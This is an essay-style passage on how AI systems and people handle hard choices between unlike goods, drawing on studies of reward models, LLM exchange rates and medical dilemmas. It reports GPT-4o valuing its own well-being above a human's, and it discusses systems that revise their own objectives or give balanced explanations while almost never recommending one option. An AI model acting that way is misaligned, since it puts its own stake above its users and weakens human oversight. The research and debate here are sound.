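The first difference matters more, but the totals don't reveal it, because they are the same whether the four rates are all permissible or are four guesses at one true rate. If engineers trained several reward models on different samples of the same data, the models might disagree only because the samples were small. Disagreement in an ensemble shows that a choice is hard only if the designers had good reason to regard every set of weights in it as permissible. The designers have to make that judgement themselves, though the ensemble can then apply it to thousands of new cases.

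### Choosing the range

Someone must therefore decide which weights to include, and this choice can determine the outcome. Every member of the ensemble would choose E over H+ if the permissible rates ran from 0.45 to 0.6, and H over E if they ran from 0.2 to 0.38. A carmaker that wanted few interruptions would have a reason to keep the range narrow, while a regulator worried about hidden value judgements might want it wide. If the ministry included every discounted rate it calculated for a school-year, from 0.22 to 0.86, a clinic programme would need more than 2,150 life-years to be clearly better than E.

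The range also creates sharp cutoffs. With rates from 0.2 to 0.6, a clinic programme with 1,501 life-years is better than E, but one with 1,499 presents a hard choice. A difference of two life-years seems too small to matter that much. The ensemble could output how many of its members rank each option higher, but someone would still have to decide how large a majority was enough, and that threshold would be another sharp cutoff.

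A single rate also has a sharp edge, and it is more dangerous. At a rate of 0.4, the system switches from schools to clinics when the clinic programme passes 1,000 life-years, without any sign that the choice was close or depended on the rate. At the ensemble's upper edge, the system switches from reporting a hard choice to choosing clinics. Setting this edge slightly too high causes an unnecessary review, while setting it slightly too low makes the system choose clinics in cases where they are better at almost every permissible rate.

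### Is a weighted sum good enough?

An engineer could reply that none of this matters much if the weights are sensible. A weighted sum with positive weights never chooses an option that another dominates. If the rate at which it trades one good for another is permissible, its choice is the best on at least one reasonable view. Because it applies the same rate every time, it also avoids the waste that inconsistent choices across districts can cause. An ensemble that tossed a coin whenever its members disagreed could cause that waste.

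Wang accepts part of this reply. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and probably dangerous, and similar limits apply to share trading and some medical decisions. In such cases the system has to act at once, and a fixed set of weights is a reasonable way to choose.

However, a weighted sum doesn't show which decisions depended on the weights. At a rate of 0.5, E beats H by 250 life-years, but the result reverses if the rate falls to 0.3. A clinic programme with 1,250 life-years also beats H by 250, and it does so at every rate. An official who saw only the margins couldn't tell which result depended on the rate. A fixed rate may also suit the test scenarios and be badly wrong elsewhere, as the Human Development Index's rate was for Zimbabwe in 2010.

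A system could combine the two approaches by acting on one permissible rate and using the ensemble to record which of its decisions would have been different at another. A car's engineers could then review how it had treated cyclists after a journey. The ministry, which has months to decide, could check the record before spending the money.

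## How language models rank unlike goods

If the ministry asks a chatbot whether to fund H or E, the answer depends on what the model learned from its training text and from a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Nobody writes a list of weights for the model like the one engineers choose for a self-driving car's penalty score, which anyone with access to the software can look up.

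### From pairwise judgements to a reward

Developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, which gives every answer a score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe the usual method. It relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

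Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent probability, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 per cent probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's judgements as closely as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour.

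Suppose 100 officials compare H (clinics) with E (schools), and 50 choose each. A reward model trained on these choices gives the two programmes equal scores. The scores would be the same whether all 100 officials thought the programmes exactly equal and tossed a coin, half firmly favoured clinics and half schools, or all 100 found the choice hard and picked one anyway.

When H+ is added, the officials split evenly between H+ and E, because ten life-years aren't enough to settle the choice, and all 100 choose H+ over H. No set of scores fits these results. The two even splits require all three programmes to have the same score, but the unanimous choice requires H+ to score far above H. The best fit puts H+ at 0.76, E at 0 and H at −0.76. This ranks all three programmes, even though the officials were evenly split between E and each of the other two. The scores imply that 68 per cent of officials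 prefer H+ to E, 68 per cent prefer E to H, and only 82 per cent prefer H+ to H.

Further training can turn a small gap in scores into a near-certain choice. Suppose 60 of the 100 officials had chosen E over H, which would put E's score 0.41 above H's. In the standard method, a number β sets the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, and training ideally multiplies the odds of choosing E by e^(gap/β). If the original model chose each programme half the time and β is 0.1, a model trained to the optimum would choose E 98 per cent of the time.

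Wang describes a more basic difficulty, the unreliability problem. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along. Or they may have found the choice hard and either simply picked one or formed a preference by thinking about it. The record of the choice is the same in all three cases, so a model trained on such records cannot reliably learn what people value. Wang considers letting people mark a choice as hard rather than tied, but doubts that most people could tell a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on the few experts who could would be undemocratic.

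People may not need to master the concept, though. The officials' answers to three ordinary questions were enough to show that something was wrong with treating H and E as equal, and developers could ask people similar sets of three questions. Totals from a crowd would still be ambiguous, because the same figures would appear if half the officials had a fixed rate of 0.3, half had a fixed rate of 0.5, and none found anything hard. Developers would therefore have to ask each person all three questions, preferably more than once.

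### Exchange rates inferred from answers

Researchers can also infer scores for outcomes by asking a finished model to compare them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave the model two outcomes at a time and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked every question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

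The researchers then fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next in a bell curve around an average. The better these utilities predict a model's choices, the more coherent the choices are. Larger models made more coherent choices. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

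Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they base this on how decisively and consistently the models answered. A model that must reply "A" or "B" can't indicate a gap in its ranking, so decisive answers don't show that the ranking is complete.

To find exchange rates, they varied the quantity of each good, such as the number of lives saved in a country, and fitted a curve:

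utility of N units = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that have equal utility. For GPT-4o, saving about ten American lives had the same utility as saving one Japanese life. The model's own well-being had a higher utility than the well-being of a middle-class American.

These rates depend heavily on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in b) / a. A model that hardly distinguishes one life from ten has a small a, so a slight preference between countries can produce a very large exchange rate. The ten-to-one figure could therefore come from a strong preference about nationality, or from a slight one combined with a weak response to the number of lives.

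The ten-to-one rate could also come from the form of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving a life in each of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, its ratings favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it answered "No preference" for every pair. The study averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so it did not recalculate the ten-to-one rate, but it shows that adding a neutral answer can remove a ranking. "No preference" may mean that the model treats the lives as equal, or it may be the reply the model was trained to give to questions about nationality. For H and E, the answer would be harder still to interpret, because it covers both a tie and a hard choice.

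### Newer models and different contexts

This coherence also appears in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit them. The study also reports a "utility-behavior gap", so utilities that predict a model's answers may be a poor guide to what motivates it in a task.

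The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* uses a similar method to show how GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and other recent models rank people, companies and countries. Its data files record a "tie" if a model's answer changes with the order of the options or if the model refuses to answer. A model that declined to rank two countries because neither was better would get the same label as one that was exactly indifferent between them.

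The exchange rates are much less stable than the broad rankings. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The overall order hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

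Some of that variation must be sampling noise, since 2.47 is the ratio of the highest of five estimates to the lowest. But in a related experiment on one of the models' country rankings, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for rewording the question. A 2.47-fold shift would be enough to reverse the ministry's decision. A model that valued a school-year at 0.25 life-years in one context and 0.62 in another would choose the clinics in the first and the schools in the second.

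Money does not provide a stable unit either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concluded from tests that a single utility measured in dollars could not reproduce models' average numerical judgements.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a subtler inconsistency than cycles. Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. If its choices depend only on one score for each item plus independent random noise, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Seven open models violated it on nearly every task, by more than sampling noise could explain, and still did so when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed. One model, deciding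 whom a runaway car should hit, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model has several internally consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. These resemble Hájek and Rabinowicz's set of permissible rankings. In the runaway-car dilemmas, one model's answers fitted a single ranking, while another's needed the equivalent of almost five, compared with 2.6 for human answers. But a model's rankings aren't necessarily all permissible. Some models also needed several rankings to compare the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct.

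### Dilemmas that divide doctors

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School founded the Human Values Project to study the values in medical AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*, Kohane describes a woman with severe anorexia who refuses to eat and whose blood tests look bad. Doctors split evenly on whether to insert a feeding tube against her will, and so did AI models. But across dozens of such cases, each model's answers reflected consistent priorities. Some models gave more weight to the patient's autonomy, others to the patient's benefit or to justice.

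*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 dilemmas to measure the priorities of doctors and language models. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options that conflict over autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, or justice, and neither dominates the other. Twenty-five US-based doctors answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times.

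In the median case, the doctors split about 18 to 7. When asked about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer every time in at least half the cases. The average correlation between the doctors' disagreement and the models' inconsistency was almost exactly zero. In the three models tested, rewording the cases changed fewer than 9 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent when the researchers repeated the same wording. Reversing the ethical content changed 23 per cent, so the models were responding to more than the wording.

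The doctors' figures measure disagreement among 25 people, while a model's figures measure how much one system's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A single doctor might also give the same answer ten times, even after finding the choice hard. The difference matters because a hospital has many doctors but may use only one model, which would give every patient with the same case the same advice.

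Chandak and colleagues estimated each model's priorities by finding the weights on the four values that best predicted its choices. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7 per cent of the total weight, while four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave it between 6.1 and 12.8 per cent. The other eight models differed from the group's priorities no more than individual doctors often did. These weights are rough because they depend on judgements about which values each option serves. When other doctors relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top priority.

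The models' written explanations were more balanced than their decisions. On average, they mentioned 86 per cent of the relevant values, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. A patient could therefore read a fair account of both options without realising that the model would almost never recommend one of them.

### Principles that conflict

Some developers give models written principles, but someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom to make that decision alignment discretion. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One principle favours an accurate answer, which might mention depression or a brain tumour. Another favours sending the user to a doctor, and a third favours reducing the user's anxiety. The best answer depends on how the principles are ranked.

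Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons by whether the relevant principles agree, conflict or do not decide the matter. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), discussing their results, emphasises that a large share of the training data falls into the last two groups. Even where the principles agreed on one answer, people often chose the other. Reward models could learn people's priorities closely, but language models trained with those reward models did not necessarily acquire them. Buyl and colleagues also found large differences between human priorities and those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

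Wang objects that counting conflicts between principles has the same flaw as a Pareto frontier, because principles can conflict even when the choice is easy. The count therefore overstates how many choices are hard, though it shows where people had to use their own judgement.

A model that handles such conflicts sensibly may still be imitating sensible answers. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter (UAB Reporter, 2026). They recommend asking new questions, because models have been trained on the existing tests and the commentary on them. They also recommend varying the format and changing relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, lying to your spouse may be more acceptable if you are planning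 a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference. Because moral norms differ between cultures, some tests may need to differ too.

### A small improvement test for models

A small improvement test would change one relevant detail by a small amount. Researchers could run it in three steps:

1. Ask a model many times to choose between H and E, and adjust the size of E until it chooses each about half the time.
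2. Ask it to choose between H+ and H, to check that it notices the improvement.
3. Ask it to choose between H+ and E.

If a model always chose H+ in the second step but split evenly in the third, that would suggest, as it does with people, that H and E were not simply tied. The even split would also break strong stochastic transitivity, so a hard choice could produce violations like those Chawla and colleagues found. But their experiments did not use slight improvements, and no published study appears to have run the full test on a language model.

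Random variation makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a single exchange rate that averages 0.4 but varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.05. It always chooses H+ over H, but it chooses H+ over E only when its rate is below 0.404, which happens 53 per cent of the time. This looks like a hard choice, although the model had an exact rate each time it answered. Distinguishing 53 per cent from 50 would take about 2,000 answers for each pair. Even then, the difference would not show that the model has a single rate, because a small improvement might also slightly shift the answers of a model with several permissible rates.

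Economists have also debated whether people's preferences are incomplete, or complete but expressed with random errors. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues against random errors because people's choices change systematically with how the options are presented. Trhlik and colleagues found that language models' choices do too. This doesn't prove that any of a model's rankings has gaps, because the model might have a different complete ranking in each context.

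Asking all three questions in one conversation, and including "equally good" and "neither better nor equal" among the possible answers, would reduce the noise. If a model answered that H and E were equally good but that H+ was not better than E, its answers would be inconsistent. The test would need unfamiliar examples, because a model trained on discussions of the small improvement argument might reproduce the textbook answers.

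Models also have trouble recognising when they have too little information about a person's preferences to predict a choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models someone's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking did not determine the answer, the models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if that bundle had one item and the other had 20. In another task, offering "not enough information" as an answer made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognising when information was missing, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient. This suggests that offering a neutral answer can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. The experiments do not test for hard choices, because the gaps were in the models'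 information about the person.

### Role-play and real purchases

Wang doubts that language models make choices at all. A model that recommends Lisbon is predicting what a decision-maker would write, which Wang calls role-playing. The model itself has no wish to eat seafood or save money. Wang applies the same argument to agents that act directly, because their underlying mechanism is the same.

However, agents now spend real money on purchases for their users. Suppose an agent can book a nine-hour flight for $300 or a five-hour flight for $360. If it books the faster one, the user pays $15 for each hour saved, whether the agent was choosing or only playing the part of a chooser. If the user would have found the choice hard, the agent has settled it without telling them, and a weighted sum hides hard choices in the same way. Wang's claim may be right about what happens inside the model, but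 the user still has as much reason to worry about how the agent trades money for time.

The claim is more convincing as a warning about questionnaires. If a model plays a different character when it writes a school essay than when it writes a news article, its survey answers may be a poor guide to how it will spend someone's money. The agent's bookings are more direct evidence. Researchers could run the small improvement test on them by cutting a dollar from the fare of the cheaper, slower flight and checking whether an agent that had been booking each flight half the time now always books that one.

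## Who should settle a hard choice

Wang identifies three ways for an AI agent to deal with a hard choice once it has recognised one. If the choice is between two flights, the agent could ask its user, pick one at random, or revise its own priorities until it prefers one. Several philosophers have concluded that only people should settle such choices. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, observes that promoters of AI present it as more just, efficient and objective than people. But objectivity is little help when neither option is better.

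### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, takes the strictest position. Like Chang, Goodman reserves the term "hard choice" for options that are on a par. The argument runs as follows:

1. Machine learning requires an objective function, which gives every option a single number.
2. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.
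3. When two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal.
4. So no objective function can represent the choice between them.
5. A person can still settle the choice rationally, by committing to one option and so creating a new reason for it.
6. Machines cannot create reasons, so they cannot settle such choices, and we should not ask them to.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to both sexes. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 60 of the women and 30 of the men would do the job well. An algorithm that recommended exactly those 90 people would find every good candidate, which satisfies a definition of fairness called equal opportunity. But it would recommend women twice as often as men, which violates another definition, demographic parity. Recommending 30 unsuitable men as well would satisfy both definitions but violate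 a third, equalised odds, under which unsuitable men and women must also have the same chance of a recommendation. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions. Goodman thinks some of them are on a par, so someone must commit to one before an engineer can write the code. Goodman suspects that companies have made little use of this research because they are reluctant to commit.

The argument also counts against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching what they choose. If a commitment creates a reason at the moment of choice, a machine could not have learned that reason from earlier choices. An official who has picked clinics over schools for ten years might commit to schools tomorrow without changing their mind about any fact.

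The first premise is the weakest. A system that holds several sets of weights and reports when they disagree, like the ensemble Wang proposes, does not reduce each option to one number. Steps 1 to 4 therefore apply to only one kind of design, though it is the usual one. The fairness example shows that the definitions conflict, but conflicting options can still be ranked, and people who disagree about fairness may each think their own definition is plainly better. Finally, a machine can output an answer when two options are on a par, so Goodman has to show that it shouldn't, which requires a reason why picking is not good enough.

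### Stopping for a person

In the magazine essay *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) argued that if designers could not make AI respect human values, it should serve only as an aid, like a calculator, and make no decisions for us. Chang takes a more accommodating view in *Human in the Loop!*. No government could enforce a worldwide ban on AI decision-making, and algorithms already decide what news people read and who gets a mortgage, so Chang proposes that machines make decisions but recognise when options are on a par, then stop and wait for a person.

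People already supervise machines in other ways, for example by launching an autonomous weapon, aborting its attack or setting the weights in a formula. Chang's proposal differs because the machine itself detects when it needs human input.

The proposal relies on Chang's claim that the way the options relate always permits us to toss a coin when the choice is uncertain, the options are incomparable, or the relevant concept is vague, but never when the options are on a par, because they then call for a commitment. It is also not enough for the machine to predict what the person would commit to. According to Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a 2025 talk that human and machine values will diverge unless the person actually commits. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who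 pick their child's career, city and spouse. None of the choices has to be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

Wang doubts the claim about coins, since tossing one to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona seems entirely reasonable. Chang's rule would also be difficult for a machine to follow. On Chang's view, a coin is unacceptable if the programmes are on a par but acceptable if "better" is merely vague. The ministry's four permissible rates split two against two on H and E in both cases, so a machine that detected the split could not tell which case it was in. It could stop every time to be safe. But Chang's rule concerns only reasons that come from the options themselves, and allows outside reasons to toss a coin, such as saving time, which is a very good reason when a car has one second to act.

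### Whose commitment?

The comparison with parents works best when the person who commits also lives with the result. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren ask what happens when a robot comes between the person who commits and the person who lives with the result. They compare commitments to promises and contracts, which create duties only because the people who make them have the authority to do so. Robots lack that authority, so if anyone can commit, it must be the designers or the users.

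Designers could program a robot to favour schools over clinics whenever the two are on a par. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that the robot would no longer treat the choice as hard, and that new hard choices would appear. For example, a rule that ranks E above H does not settle how to rank H+. They also doubt that designers have the right kind of authority. Nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place, and someone who rigs a voting machine controls the result without having the right to decide it.

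Users have the authority to settle a hard choice but are absent when the robot acts. A delivery robot could stop and phone its owner, but that would make it less autonomous and limit where it is useful. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a robot might treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin, though they think this needs a closer look.

They are too pessimistic about deciding in advance. Legislatures and boards make binding rules for cases they have not seen, and a law is still the legislature's decision when a clerk applies it later. The committee that set the weights for allocating donated lungs in the United States did much the same. A carmaker's engineers may lack the authority to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear, but a regulator could have it.

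Designers face the question of who should decide even when their product makes no choices itself. In value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed, designers identify the values of everyone a technology will affect and try to build them in. They may find that one type of nuclear reactor is more secure and another more sustainable. Surveys can show which one people prefer, and an ethical theory can list the values at stake, but neither necessarily shows which reactor is better. Some philosophers argue that designers should add parity to the method, so that they can recognise such cases and commit openly to one option. If a news feed could show people either a wide range of opinions or the ones they already hold, the decision might belong to the company, to each user or to the public, depending on how far the effects spread. The advice to be open about the decision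 is useful even if parity does not exist, because someone who explains these cases by vagueness could accept it too.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, move the whole problem from one person's deliberation to politics. The people a system affects have different interests and unequal power, so developers should not settle hard choices on their behalf. Developers should instead create ways for people to object throughout the system's life, and treat dissent as information that the design may be wrong. Dobbe and colleagues identify a dilemma at each of four stages, which would look like this if the ministry built a system to allocate its budget:

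- **Deciding what the system is for.** Including more people makes the result more legitimate but agreement harder to reach.
- **Choosing what it represents.** A system that counts only school-years ignores whether pupils learn anything, while one that tries to measure learning may measure it badly.
- **Testing it.** The system may meet its written specification and still work badly in real districts.
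- **Running it.** People need to be able either to leave or to complain effectively. Villagers can't opt out of the national budget, so they need a way to complain.

Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to keep open the option of not building the system at all.

This approach suits public decisions better than a theory of individual commitment does, but it does not distinguish political disputes from hard choices. If half the villagers firmly prefer clinics and half firmly prefer schools, the ministry has a dispute that a vote could reasonably settle, though perhaps nobody finds the choice hard. If every villager is torn, the choice is hard but there is no dispute, and a vote would only add up people's arbitrary picks. Channels for dissent also give the ministry no way to judge when it has heard enough, and a well-organised minority could use them to block every decision.

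### The Resolution Problem

Wang separates recognising a hard choice from resolving it, which means forming a preference where there was none by deliberating, without learning new facts. Sartre's student might come to see himself as someone who fights, and so prefer to join the Free French. If he tossed a coin, he would have an answer but still no preference.

The Resolution Problem is that AI systems cannot do this. Some can modify their own reward functions, but only under higher-level rules that people wrote for human purposes. Wang thinks this limit may not be permanent.

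Suppose the ministry's system starts with rates from 0.2 to 0.6, reviews its past decisions, and narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.6. It now ranks E higher, although it has no new information about clinics or schools. A sceptic could ask what this process lacks that a person's has. Wang would answer that the system followed a rule its designers gave it. But people's ways of reconsidering their priorities are also shaped by outside influences, including their upbringing, so the difference may be one of degree. Whether the ministry should allow such a system is a separate question, and Wang's reasons for caution are convincing. A machine that can change its objectives may adopt ones we reject, its decisions become harder to explain, and some trade-offs may be for people to make even if a machine could make them well.

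Wang gives trust and accountability as reasons to let machines resolve hard choices. If a client's preferences have gaps and the agent's do not, the agent will act on preferences the client never had, and the client has reason not to trust it. Much of this worry would go away if the agent recognised the gaps, even if it could not resolve them. The accountability argument is that a random pick breaks the link between an agent's own aims and what it does, so it is hard to hold the agent responsible for the result. This matters only if machines can be responsible for anything, which most philosophers doubt. Whoever decided to use a lottery is still answerable for that decision.

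### A car, a liver and a budget

The three ways out have different strengths.

| | Ask a person | Pick at random | Let the machine revise its objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow | Immediate | Usually fast |
| Accountability | The person, if they had time to think | Whoever approved the lottery | Unclear |
| Safety | Depends on the person's attention | Good if every option in the draw is acceptable | Objectives may drift |
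| Legitimacy | Depends on the person's authority | Equal chances, but no reason for the result | Weak when the choice affects other people |

For a car deciding whether to overtake a cyclist, asking a person is the worst of the three options. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres a second, so it would travel 70 metres while a driver took five seconds to understand the situation. The driver would be formally accountable for something they had no real chance to control. Tossing a coin is fast enough, but the car would have to stick to the first result, because if it tossed again at every moment it might pull out and then fall back. A car that revised its own weights in response to passengers' ratings would probably learn to overtake more, since passengers rate the journey and cyclists don't. A fixed weight from within the permissible range is better than any of these. A regulator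 could set it after hearing from cyclists as well as drivers, so people would still decide the rule that the car applies.

A hospital has only hours to place a donated liver, but the policy for ranking patients can take years to write. In the earlier example, one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 800 miles from the donor, while the other has a score of 30 and is 50 miles away. If penalties of 0.005 and 0.008 points per mile are both permissible, the first puts the sicker patient ahead and the second puts the nearer one ahead. Drawing one of the two penalties at random would give each patient an even chance. That has some appeal as a way of respecting both claims, but patients could not check the result against a published rule, and a hospital that wanted to cheat could blame the draw. Asking a doctor to decide each case would invite favouritism. If the system could revise the penalty,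 patients who joined the waiting list under one rule might lose a liver under another that nobody had approved. Here too, people should choose the penalty in advance, and a lottery could break any exact ties.

The choice between H and E is different because the ministry has months to decide, and the decision may not recur. The ministry therefore has time to ask people. A system that revised its rate from 0.3 to 0.5 would move the whole budget from clinics to schools without any citizen's agreement. A lottery would be safe, since both programmes are acceptable, and some people might think it fair. But citizens can reasonably expect officials to look for a reason to prefer one programme before resorting to a lottery.

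### Do people do better?

Chang and Wang both assume that people can recognise hard choices, but the evidence is mixed. Wang doubts that most people could report them reliably in a survey, and people in the kidney-allocation experiment by Keswani and colleagues sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. Someone who saw each question only once would have had no sign that they might answer it differently the following week. A machine that compared several permissible rates might detect hard choices that people miss, if people had chosen the rates well.

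Giving a choice to a person doesn't guarantee that they will deliberate, either. If a system passed an official 200 hard choices in an eight-hour day, the official would have less than two and a half minutes for each, and would probably approve whatever the system listed first. Even a neutral summary can influence the result. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment shifted people's priorities despite instructions not to recommend anything, and the one in Teng and colleagues' experiment changed moral judgements without seeming unusually persuasive. Neither experiment tested officials who supervise an automated system, but both suggest that a person asked to make the final decision may sincerely believe it is entirely their own even when the system's output has influenced it.

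The ministry could test for this. Officials could record their own view before they see the system's, and the system could hide its ranking from a random half of them. It could also include easy cases with the wrong recommendation, such as three school-years over H, to identify officials who approve without reading.

There is also a case for sparing people the decision. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* discusses choices in which every option leaves some moral obligation unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People cope by pretending the choice was not tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and bearing the guilt. Danaher argues that passing such a choice to a machine can reduce the moral and psychological burden, so it is sometimes good that nobody is responsible for the result. Danaher adds that some designs make the burden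 heavier.

The argument has force for an exhausted doctor on a night shift. It is weaker for a ministry, because relieving officials of the decision would leave patients and parents with nobody to question about it. A minister can share the burden with colleagues and still have a duty to explain the decision.

Lawyers face a similar division of labour. *Trust Me* (2026) predicts that AI will soon do much of the technical and knowledge-based work that lawyers do now. NYSBA's *AI Accelerates Operational Intelligence, Not Wisdom* argues that this will concentrate lawyers' responsibility in the remaining decisions, which involve ambiguity and competing values, so fewer lawyers will make more consequential choices. But lawyers may learn to make those choices by doing the routine work first. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law that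 AI has written or substantially shaped can be as legitimate as law made by people, and separates this question from problems such as accuracy and transparency, which we can at least imagine solving. If a judge must choose between two readings of a statute and neither is better, making the software more accurate won't give it the authority to choose.

### Experts, surveys and citizens

The advice to "ask a person" leaves open who should decide on a public budget. Experts should estimate how many life-years and school-years each programme would add. They can also rule out some exchange rates, such as those based on a mistake about what schooling does. But once the facts are clear, an epidemiologist has no special authority to choose between rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and a panel of health economists might favour clinics simply because they know more about them.

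Surveys reach far more people and can show how widely their rates vary, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers. If 55 per cent of citizens give a rate of 0.3 and 45 per cent give 0.6, the median is 0.3, which favours the clinics, while the mean is 0.435, which favours the schools. Most respondents will also have answered in a few minutes, without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

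A citizens' panel gives a smaller group of people time to question experts and each other. The ministry could select them by lot. Discussion can change what people are willing to accept, as it did for the women in Andhra Pradesh whom Nussbaum described. It also lets people say that they find the choice hard, which they cannot do on a questionnaire with two boxes. But a small panel can be unrepresentative by chance. If the public is evenly split, a panel of 100 people will start with at least 55 on one side about 37 per cent of the time. Confident speakers may dominate, and whoever picks the experts can influence the result.

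The ministry can ask experts to estimate the effects, use a survey to help show which rates people hold, and have a panel argue about the cases in which those rates differ. The minister should still make the final decision, because voters can remove a minister but not a panel or an algorithm. If the panel finds no reason to prefer H or E, the minister can commit to one and defend it, or hold a public lottery and admit that the arguments did not settle the matter.
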